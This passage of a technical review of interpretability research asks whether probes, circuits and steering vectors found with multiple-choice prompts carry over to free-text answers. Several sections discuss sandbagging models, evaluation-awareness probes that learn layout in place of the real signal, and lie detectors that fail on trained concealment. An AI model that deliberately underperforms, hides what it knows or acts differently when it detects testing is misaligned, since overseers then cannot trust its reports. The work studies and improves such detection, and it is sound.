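| Accuracy in free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy with letters reassigned | 69.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
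| Urgency probe on the case text (letters / free text) | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| Urgency probe at the end of the prompt (letters / free text) | 0.871 / 0.879 | 0.836 / 0.796 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Removing the options raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy and lowered the larger one's. Qwen also did worse without them, but its difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Each model's accuracy changed in the same direction with a more structured version of each case, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because C is an acceptable answer in 38 of the 60 cases. A model that always answered C would score 63%, more than the smaller Gemma scored with lettered options.

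In 13 of the 14 cases that model got right only in free text, it had chosen B in the multiple-choice format but wrote advice that amounted to C. When the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the four options, average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to the free-text score. A simple preference for the letter B would not explain this, since the model kept its original letter only 22% of the time but its original advice 64% of the time. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to have interfered mainly with matching the advice to a letter in this model, though it is unclear why the usual order caused so much trouble.

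The larger Gemma model needs a different explanation. Reassigning the letters lowered its accuracy to 76.3%, still above its free-text score. It got six cases right with letters but wrong in free text, and in five of these its free-text advice was off by one level of urgency. Four replies made the advice depend on further information, but they don't explain the gap either, because the graders counted all four as right.

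Even so, grading can create differences between the formats. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With identical patient messages, the models scored 84.4% when answering with letters and 78.7% when answering in free text. On the four cases where only D was acceptable, 21% of letter answers and 50% of free-text answers were graded as not urgent enough.

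All of those low free-text grades were Cs. For a possible diabetic emergency, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The graders had to turn this advice into one letter, and they often chose C. When the same models had to give a letter themselves, they chose D for that patient every time. The advice may have been much the same in both formats, but each format produced a separate reply, so the researchers say they can't tell how much of the difference came from the grading.

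That paper also reports a case where answering with a letter made models do worse. Given one description of an asthma attack, three of five models chose the right letter between 0% and 24% of the time, but recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text replies. Neither format seems to consistently make models look better at triage.

### Some of the similarity has to be there

The urgency probes used a model's sparse-autoencoder features to predict whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. On the case text, they worked almost perfectly and equally well in both formats. This is weak evidence that the model understands the case in the same way whether or not it has to choose a letter, because a model's state at any token depends only on the text up to that point (causal masking), so the result could hardly have been different.

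In this experiment, the case comes first and the options come after it. At every token of the case, the model has therefore read exactly the same text in both formats, and its states must be the same. Comparing the two probes amounts to comparing a measurement with itself. (The small differences in the table presumably come from numerical rounding and from one token at the end of the message that Qwen splits differently.)

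Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and checked it. The features that respond to medical content differed between formats by less than 1% on the case text alone, and so did randomly chosen features.

When the researchers measured each feature by its highest activation anywhere in the prompt, the medical features still looked the same in both formats, while the random ones changed. For the medical features, the highest activation was in the case text at least 98% of the time, so adding the options made no difference. Causal masking does not guarantee this result, because the options could have activated the same features more strongly than the case did.

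None of this can show whether knowing the format changes how a model reads a case. To test that, the researchers would have to put the options before the case, so that the format could affect the reading. They did move the instructions to the front in one experiment with the smaller Gemma model, but that experiment tested whether the model's state at the end of the prompt predicts which cases will switch between right and wrong when the format changes. Moving the instructions made the prediction slightly better for one change of format and clearly worse for another.

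### What happens at the end of the prompt

The two formats give the model different text, so its internal states at the end of the prompt can differ too. In both Gemma models, the 20 most active features at the end of the prompt were almost completely different with and without options. In Qwen, about ten of the 20 were the same.

The medical features were inactive in all 60 cases at the point where the model chooses its letter. None of them was among the 20 most active features at the end of the free-text prompt either, and the urgency probes weakened at the end of the prompt by about the same amount in both formats. Because these changes happen in both formats, they don't show that multiple choice switches off the model's medical knowledge, and they can't explain why the answers differ.

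The probes' weaker results at the end may not reflect a loss of information. On the case text, a probe could use each feature's highest activation over the whole message, but at the end it had only one token. In Qwen, the end probe did no better than chance, yet the model still chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, across all levels of urgency, so some information about urgency must have reached the letter. The probe may have missed this information, perhaps because Qwen's sparse autoencoder failed to reproduce about a third of the model's state, or the information may have arrived in the last few layers.

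The researchers also calculated how much each active feature directly pushed the four letters up or down. Features most active on the scaffold accounted for 93% of the total push in the smaller Gemma and 92% in the larger one. But the scaffold includes phrases such as "Go to the ER now", so these features may well carry medical content. The total also counts pushes that raise all four letters equally and so don't affect the choice. When the researchers compared only the chosen letter with the runner-up in the larger model, features most active on the case accounted for 23% of the difference.

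In the smaller Gemma model, the researchers removed the three features most closely associated with the scaffold and, separately, subtracted the average difference between the two formats from the model's state. These interventions changed between 0 and 2 of the 60 answers. This is only weak evidence against a causal role, because both interventions were small. The first removed about 0.4% of the state's size on average, and even the strongest version of the second amounted to less than 7%.

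Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format effect is most visible near answer selection, but they leave its cause open. Their best evidence is probably the experiment with reassigned letters, because it changed only the labels and removed most of the smaller model's deficit. The internal measurements differ between the two formats at the end of the prompt, but they don't show which parts of the model produce the letter or the written advice. The researchers plan to use activation patching to find those parts.

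### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The third study tested whether using the same parts in two formats is related to answering correctly. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models 2,000 sums such as "44 + 22", written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

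To find the parts involved, the researchers paired each sum with a version that had its signs flipped, such as "44 − 22". They recorded the model's answers to both and looked for the units that made it prefer the first answer to the second. (A unit here is a single neuron in a feed-forward block.) Patching every unit separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects all at once:

$$\mathrm{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

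The first factor is how much unit $i$'s activation differs between the original sum $x$ and the flipped sum $x'$. The second is how sensitive the model's preference $M$ is to that unit. Because $M$ is based on the model's own answers, right or wrong, the method also works in formats where the model usually fails. The researchers averaged the scores over all the sums and called the top 1% of units the circuit for that format.

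They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. This means that about 25%, 14% and 13% of the units in the digit circuit were also in the other circuit, compared with 1% expected by chance.

Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation across the 13 models was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, where it was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, even the English figure is uncertain (a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92). Better models might have more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons.

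Comparing different sums within one model avoids that problem. For each sum, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the units in the digit circuit and called the total its loading. In English, a higher loading went with a correct answer in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. When a worded sum barely engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong, but when it did engage the circuit, the model might still fail. We would expect this if the model needs these units to solve worded sums but can still fail at another step, such as putting the result into words.

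The researchers also ran the actual intervention. While a model processed the flipped sum, they gave the units of the digit circuit the values they had on the original sum, and measured how far the model's preference moved back to its original answer. The preference generally moved further on sums the model solved correctly. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and was much stronger than for random units. The digit circuit therefore affects the answers to worded sums, though this doesn't show that engaging it more strongly would correct a wrong answer.

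When the researchers selected sums so that Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time in every format, the circuit found in any one format predicted success in all the others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53, so digits don't seem to be special. However, the model's uncertainty about its next token is at least as useful for predicting whether an answer is right. It explained about as much of the variation as the circuit did in English (12% against 11%) and far more in Spanish (20% against 5%).

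### How much overlap is a lot?

Only a quarter of the units in the digit circuit reappear in English, but circuits for a single task can also vary a great deal with the method used to find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two attribution methods on the same tasks and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16 between the neurons they selected. That paper used different cut-offs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but its result suggests that an overlap of 0.145 between two formats is weaker evidence against a shared circuit than it may seem.

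Circuits can also look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. Circuits found with rare tokens had different connections from those found with common ones. Yet connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained models to follow two separate rules. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also found groups of heads that overlapped little but served a similar function.

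A more direct test is to take the circuit found in one version of a task and see whether it can do the other version. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 136 pairs of task variants. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The typical overlap between the two circuits was 0.54 when both worked and 0.55 when only one did, so overlap did not distinguish these two groups. It was somewhat lower (0.45) when neither worked.

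Rai and colleagues also warn against mixing prompts of different kinds before looking for a circuit. When they combined sums with questions about which object was in which box, they found a circuit that worked well on both tasks, although the circuit found for each task alone barely worked on the other. Someone who pooled multiple-choice and open-ended prompts could likewise mistake two circuits for one. Opiełka and colleagues averaged over formats when they ranked heads by their effects, but they also ranked heads within each format, which is how they found the three that mattered in every format.

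### Where the three studies agree

The main studies measured quite different things:

| | Opiełka and colleagues | Fraile Navarro and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of format | open-ended to multiple choice, English to French or Spanish | free text to multiple choice | digits to words |
| Parts examined | attention heads | sparse-autoencoder features | feed-forward neurons |
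| How they chose the parts | effect on the answer, or consistency across formats | response to medical text | effect on the answer |
| Causal evidence across formats | yes | no | yes |

The studies all found that format greatly affects what happens at the end of the prompt. The function vectors, the most active features and the most influential neurons all changed with the format. The two studies that traced effects on the answer also found that some of the same parts matter in more than one format. This gives some reason to expect multiple-choice findings to apply to free text, but a shared head or neuron can still carry different information in each format.

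The studies agree less than they seem to on whether the content of a question looks the same inside the model in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues compared states after the model had read entirely different prompts, so the similarity of their concept vectors was a real finding, even though they had picked the heads for that similarity. In the triage study, causal masking guaranteed most of the similarity. De Varda and colleagues say they did not test whether their shared neurons represent the same numbers or carry out the same steps in each format.

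The arithmetic result probably makes transfer between multiple choice and free text look easier than it is. In both versions of the arithmetic task, the model has to add 44 and 22 and has no list of answers to choose from. Multiple choice also requires the model to judge the options and find a letter, and it may let the model skip working out the answer. If a circuit found with lettered options has a low loading on free text, that might therefore be only because there is no letter to find, and not because the model is about to fail.

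### Answers many tokens long

All three studies read or changed the model's state before it wrote anything. Opiełka and colleagues scored only the first token of a one-word answer. De Varda and colleagues scored complete answers, but they looked for neurons only at the last position of the prompt, so they would have missed any that affected the answer only while the model was writing the rest of the number.

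The problem is greatest in the triage study, because it is the only one of the three with long replies. In multiple choice, the state at the end of the prompt produces the letter that gives the model's triage decision. In free text, the same position may produce only "Based" or "Hello", and the advice to see a doctor within two days may come a hundred tokens later. By then the model can have attended to the patient's message many more times. Finding no medical features before the first word is therefore no evidence that they are absent when the model writes its recommendation, and the researchers didn't measure them at that point.

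Work on related vectors suggests that it matters which token position a researcher records. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. A long reply has no single colon like this, so a researcher who records only one position could easily miss the moment when the relevant heads are active.

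*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) tried to extend a similar vector from one-token answers to longer text. The method learns from examples how to turn the model's current state into a vector for the task. The researchers fitted it to the state before the first word or to the states before every word, and added the vector either once at the start or at every step. None of the four combinations worked as well as putting the examples in the prompt.

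## Do probes trained on multiple-choice prompts read the same thing in free text?

Researchers usually want a probe to detect something about meaning or situation, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is taking a test. But a probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples in its training data. If one group consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of chat messages, the list of options separates them perfectly, and the probe may learn nothing else. (The urgency probes in the triage study avoided this only because they read the same case text in both formats.)

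### When layout and label go together

Suppose that a model's state is the sum of two parts:

$$h = c\,u + f\,v$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a test and −1 for ordinary use, $f$ is 1 for a prompt laid out like a benchmark question and −1 for free text, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions. If every test in the training data looks like a benchmark question and no ordinary request does, $c$ and $f$ are always equal. A simple probe subtracts the average state for ordinary requests from the average state for tests, which gives the direction $w = 2(u+v)$. Its score for a new prompt is

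$$w \cdot h = 2\left(c\,|u|^2 + f\,|v|^2\right)$$

For an ordinary request in a benchmark layout, $c$ is −1 and $f$ is 1. If layout affects the state more than the situation does, the score is positive and the probe labels the request a test, even though the model represents the situation correctly. If the training data had all four combinations of situation and layout in equal numbers, the layout would cancel out and the probe's direction would be $2u$.

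*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) looks for this problem in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. Devbunova crossed context with format to get four sets of prompts, and trained probes on the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, the usual contrast in this research. The paired probe was trained on all four sets.

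| Prompts | Source | Standard probe: "evaluation" | Paired probe: "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, free-form | users' first messages to a chatbot | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | the same kind of messages, rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

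The standard probe mislabelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as "evaluation" after a language model rewrote them as benchmark items, and the figure was almost the same at every layer. Length is unlikely to explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests "evaluation" when the rewriting made them sound academic but left them free-form. Some early rewrites accidentally included answers, but removing these raised the error rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

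The standard probe clearly responds to layout, but it is less clear whether it misclassifies the rewritten requests. They count as ordinary use only because of where they came from, and the text contains no sign of that origin. A person who saw a question with four lettered options would probably call it a test too.

The drop to 7.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. Devbunova had no real conversational evaluations, so she used the first line of each MuTual dialogue instead. Without the task that made it part of a test, a single line of everyday conversation contains little that could reveal an evaluation. If a probe labels all of these lines "evaluation", it has probably learned to recognise MuTual, whose lines are also shorter than the chat messages. It could also have learned the style of the model that rewrote the requests. Devbunova tested the paired probe on new prompts from the same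 four sources, so such shortcuts would have worked on those prompts too.

Another of her results supports this suspicion. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as "evaluation", although researchers wrote those prompts to test models' safety. A probe that had learned a general concept of being tested should have labelled at least some of them that way.

### What this means for earlier evaluation-awareness probes

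Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between tests and deployment. They trained their preferred probe on multiple-choice prompts. For example, they asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, with the options (A) Yes and (B) No, and compared its internal states at the two answer letters. They balanced the letters so that the probe could not simply learn to tell A from B.

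They then averaged the probe's score over every token of other prompts. On a separate dataset, this average ranked test prompts above deployment prompts 82% of the time, compared with 58% for a rule based on length and 60% for one that counted special characters. The probe also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception datasets as test-like.

Devbunova's criticism applies to only part of this work. Both prompts in each of Nguyen and colleagues' pairs had the same layout, so their preferred probe could not have learned layout as a substitute for the label. But they tested how well it generalised by comparing benchmarks with real user messages, which differ in layout. They noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some user messages containing benchmark-style maths problems. Counting special characters is a crude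 way to rule out an effect of layout.

Other researchers have since built on the probe. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) uses it to pick the most "deployment-like" of seven rewrites of each benchmark prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trains probes with the same data and method on models of different sizes. If the probe partly detects layout, the chosen rewrites may just be those that look least like benchmark questions, and some of the apparent increase in evaluation awareness in larger models could be greater sensitivity to layout.

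### Reading an answer that the model conceals

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger physical reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this to models that underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The method takes the model's state $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$ of question $q$. On a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it averages the difference between the right option $c$ and the other options:

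$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\right)$$

Here $k_q$ is the number of options. For a new question, the method projects each option's state onto $w$ and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer the model recognises. This resembles the correctness signal that other researchers found on options in ordinary multiple choice.

When a prompt told models to answer wrongly, the method found the correct answer they were concealing 70% to 87% of the time across eight models. On questions the models did not know, it found the correct answer 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also worked on models that researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. After researchers used unlearning to remove the knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, the method's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to its accuracy on questions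 the models did not know.

Free-form questions have no options to compare, so Dingeto samples candidate answers from the model, both when it is sandbagging and when a prompt or trigger gets it to answer properly. He puts each distinct candidate after the question in a separate prompt and reads the model's state at the candidate's last token.

| Trained sandbagging models | Listed options (MMLU) | Sampled candidates (TriviaQA) |
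|---|---|---|
| Finds the concealed answer | 82% | 74% |
| Same task from the text alone | 30% | 68% |
| Tells concealed from unknown answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| Same task from behaviour alone | 0.645 | about 0.65 |

In free form, a classifier that used only the candidates' text did nearly as well as the probe, so the similar accuracies of 82% and 74% may not mean that the probe reads the same thing in both formats. Dingeto explains that the right answer to a factual question is often also the most relevant candidate, and bases the free-form claim on the detector in the third row. That detector differs between the formats. With listed options, it compares the recognised answer with the one the model gave. In free form, this comparison did not separate the groups well, so the detector uses the highest recognition score of any candidate instead.

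On an honest model, the method picked the right candidate 71% of the time, compared with 42% for guessing and 56% for choosing the answer the model gave most often. These figures cover only questions for which the model had produced both right and wrong answers.

Whether this counts as transfer depends on what one wanted to transfer. The model can recognise a right answer without rival options or option letters in the prompt. But the researcher still supplies the answer and tests how right it looks to the model. The method doesn't read the answer from the model's state while the model writes a reply, and it can't find an answer that is missing from the samples. An auditor who doesn't know how to make a sandbagging model answer properly may never obtain the right answer to test.

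Dingeto shows that a direction fitted on one multiple-choice dataset works on others with little loss, but does not report how well a direction fitted on listed options works on free-form candidates. There is therefore better evidence that the recognition test works in free form than that a single probe transfers between the two formats. *Inside-Out* (2025), which looks for factual knowledge that models do not express, has a similar limitation because its probe also classifies a question together with a supplied answer.

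### Recognising a name and producing it

The three mythology tasks in Chelombitko and colleagues' study do not require the same knowledge. This weakens their claim that generation causes the gap between the scores (79% for the probe, 67% for selection from a list and 26% for free generation).

The researchers gave the model a name and a role, as in "Thor embodies the role of the supreme sky god", and trained the probe to identify the culture. For the selection task, they listed ten names for the same role, one from each culture. A model can pick the Norse sky god from this list just by associating the right name with Norse culture, which is almost the same association that the probe tests. Without the list, the model also has to associate the name with the god's role.

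The grading also makes free generation harder. The reference answer for the Norse sky god is Thor, although the researchers note that Odin is the chief sky god of Norse tradition. A model that writes "Odin" would presumably get no credit, but it would easily pick Thor from the list, where Thor is the only Norse name.

The three scores do not fall steadily from the probe to list selection to free generation. In five models, selecting from a list was more accurate than the probe. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 69% with the probe, 95% when selecting from the list and 43% in free generation. The probe therefore does not measure all the information a model holds about a culture.

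The researchers also patched states between prompts about different cultures. Patching in the last quarter of the network changed which of two names the model favoured more often than patching earlier did. This is causal evidence, but only about a choice between two names the researchers had picked. It doesn't show that the model had retrieved the right name during free generation and then failed to write it.

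Models could retrieve some of the missing names when asked in a different language. The share of correct names rose by 8 percentage points over the better language alone when a correct answer in either English or a language associated with the culture was enough. This is a small part of the 41-point gap between selection and generation. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers started with the same word only 1.1% of the time. This looks more like failure to recall a name than like one dominant answer suppressing the right one.

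### Truth probes on short and long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on short answers work on long ones. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect invented names, dates and citations. Some were trained only on short answers to trivia questions, and others only on long replies full of facts. On long replies, the short-trained probes had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than the long-trained ones, however many examples they were trained on. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On short answers, the long-trained probes were less than 0.05 behind the short-trained ones.

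A gap of 0.10 is large here because the researchers' main linear probe reached 0.85 on long replies from this model, while a simple measure based on the probability the model assigned to its own words reached 0.76. If the long-trained probes in the comparison were about as good as the main one, a short-trained probe had little advantage over that simple measure. Another language model with web search produced the labels, and it agreed with a human annotator on 84% of a sample of 50, so all these scores are somewhat uncertain.

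The asymmetry makes sense because a trivia answer contains one claim in a predictable place, while a long reply mixes true and false claims with text that isn't a claim at all. Training on long replies gives a probe more varied examples, including short factual phrases much like trivia answers.

Multiple-choice questions may be poor training data for probes, even when the probes are used on other multiple-choice questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain true and false statements and applied them to answers from MMLU and TriviaQA. On MMLU, these probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. In one test on TriviaQA, a probe accepted 80% of the model's sampled answers, and accuracy rose from 55% among all the answers to 64% among those accepted. This means the probe rejected only about 7% of the right answers but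 accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues did not test long answers, or probes trained on MMLU and applied to free text.

How well a probe works also depends on where the false claim appears. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the falsehood, but poorly when more conversation followed it. The probes read only the model's state at the end of the prompt, which may hold little information about an earlier claim. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies helped considerably. A closing phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every prompt the same ending.

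None of these probes was trained on letter answers. The closest were trained on the words "yes" and "no", and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on one-sentence answers in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They told Llama 3.3 70B and two other models to play characters such as a flat-earther, then asked factual questions. In their first test, true answers came from the normal assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's instructions. They then removed this cue by placing both answers after the same instructions. The table gives AUROC for Llama.

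| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Did you lie?" after many answers | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Such statements as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 |
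| The researchers' new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The "Did you lie?" probe seemed excellent when true and false answers came with different instructions, but when the instructions were the same, it ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. As with layout, the prompts contained a hidden label, this time in the instructions. Format also had a large effect. Presenting statements as assistant replies and reading the model's state at the end of the reply raised the score from 0.628 to 0.899.

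Closed questions can still be useful training data. The new training set includes yes/no questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, alongside statements and their negations. It pairs each question with both answers and labels each answer true or false, so whether an answer follows the instructions no longer predicts whether it is correct. A probe trained on this set worked on written sentences, though the researchers expect other hidden cues remain.

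Even within free text, a probe can fail when the reason for lying changes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced the "Did you lie?" method and tested it and other detectors on models that lied because a prompt told them to and on models trained to conceal something. The median accuracy of detectors based on activations or token probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, while a probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A failed transfer from multiple choice to free text could therefore be due to a change in the kind of falsehood as well as the change in format.

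Probes have clearly transferred across a change of layout in at least one case. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) trained probes to identify the current step in maths solutions that followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2" template. The probes also worked without retraining on free-form solutions, including those with no step markers. However, both formats contain extended reasoning, so this is an easier change than going from a single-letter answer to a paragraph.

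A probe can also score well on free text by using information already in the text. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states add to what a detector can learn from the prompt, the answer and the token probabilities. They used cybersecurity questions and trained a separate probe for each format. The probes did better on open-ended answers than on multiple choice, yet in Llama the hidden states added only 0.004 to the AUROC in the open-ended task, compared with 0.039 in multiple choice. The open-ended task was to produce an identifier for a security weakness or attack technique, and the identifier alone was nearly always enough to determine whether it was real.

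### Does the model use what the probe reads?

All the scores so far concern information that can be read from a model's states. Some researchers also changed that information to see whether the model uses it.

Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the direction from their evaluation-awareness probe to the model's states recovered less than 5% of the loss, or about 2 percentage points. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model does not use this representation when it underperforms, though the direction they added may have been too weak to matter.

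Dingeto found a clearer effect. Adding the recognition direction at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the model seems to make some use of this information when it picks from a list. The experiment does not show that the model uses it when it writes an answer in free text.

In Anthropic's study of withheld answers (November 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, but the "correct answer" feature still picked out the right option in about 93% of cases.

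The errors came from the attention heads that normally find the right option. A feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted with features for harmful content, which reduced the heads' attention to the right answer. Turning down the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. With two options, an accuracy of 48.1% is about chance, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong answer. The heads seem to have attended about equally to both options.

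The researchers did not test whether the same intervention makes the model write a free-text answer it would otherwise withhold. They did look for related patterns, and found that the refusal feature interacts similarly with a feature for medical symptoms, which is relevant when the model tells a user to see a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. They found something similar when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a legitimate template. These cases suggest that parts of the mechanism are also active when the model writes free text. But in free text the model can refuse openly or change the subject, while the two-option format only let it choose the right or wrong letter.

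## Do steering vectors taken from letter choices change what a model writes?

Researchers often build steering vectors from multiple-choice prompts, although they usually want to change what a model writes. Someone who says that steering transfers to free text could be making any of three claims:

1. The vector transfers. Researchers build it from letter choices, add it while the model writes free text, and the text changes as intended.
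2. The method transfers. The recipe that produced the vector also works when researchers start again from written answers.
3. The diagnostic transfers. A measurement that predicts how well steering works in multiple choice also predicts it in free text.

The same method for extracting steering vectors can work with both multiple-choice and free-form prompts yet produce vectors that point in different directions, so its success in both formats doesn't show that a vector taken from one will work in the other.

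### How to build a vector from letters

The standard method, contrastive activation addition, comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Later papers cite it as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024.) One of their questions asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researchers run the prompt twice, once with (A) already filled in as the answer and once with (B). They record the model's state at the letter in both runs and average the difference over hundreds of questions:

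$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question with its options, $c^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c^-$ is the other letter and $a_L$ is the state at layer $L$. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ at every position after the prompt. A positive multiple should increase the behaviour (here corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction) and a negative one should reduce it.

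The subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common, such as the question and the list of options. A plain average keeps these, which may be why a model wrote an opening bracket when Opiełka and colleagues added a function vector from multiple-choice prompts to an open-ended one. But the two runs also end in different letters, so the vector can mix the letter with the behaviour, just as a probe can mix layout with label if the two are correlated in its training data. If the answer that shows the behaviour is A in 70% of the questions, 40% of the difference between the two letters stays in the average, and the vector will also push the model towards the letter A. The letters cancel out if that answer is A in half the questions.

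This matters in practice because the letter signal is easy to detect. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the model's internal states by letter, but they could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network.

Even when the letters are balanced, the vector can represent more than the behaviour, because it includes anything that regularly accompanies the answer showing that behaviour. Some datasets have "Yes" and "No" as their options, for example, so *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced those words too. Other correlated features are harder to remove. If a model would normally refuse a request, the letter for complying is an answer it would not have given, and the vector may partly represent that mismatch. The vector could also represent something like "pick the option that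 consents", which is of little use in free-form writing because there are no options to pick.

A steering vector can work better for one answer letter than the other, even when the letters were balanced in its training data. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two models and measured how fast the gap between the two answers' logits changed as they increased the vector's multiplier. In several datasets, the gap moved in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when the self-aware answer was A. Because the training letters were balanced, this bias must come from how the model responds to the vector. Averaging over both letters hides the bias, and it is unclear whether the vector's strength in free text would match its strength for A, for B, or neither.

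Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, doubt that the model's internal state at the answer letter represents the behaviour. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a question about secretly keeping a hoard of gold, filled in the letter for keeping it, added the wealth-seeking vector and let the model continue. It wrote that it could not recommend keeping the gold. In Panickssery and colleagues' example about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model instead justified the letter the researchers had filled in. These are single examples, and the outcome may depend on how strongly the model tends to reject the option. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the options. They directly optimise a vector to raise the probability of a complete written answer that shows the behaviour and lower the probability of an opposing answer.

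### The same vector in both formats

Panickssery and colleagues tested the vectors they took from letter choices on 50 new questions for each of seven behaviours. In multiple choice, they measured the probability of the letter that matched the behaviour. For free text, they removed the options, or wrote new questions in the case of sycophancy, and had GPT-4 rate the written answers from 0 to 10. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B Chat with the vector subtracted, with no vector, and with the vector added.

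| Behaviour | Letters (probability): subtract / none / add | Free text (score out of 10): subtract / none / add |
|---|---|---|
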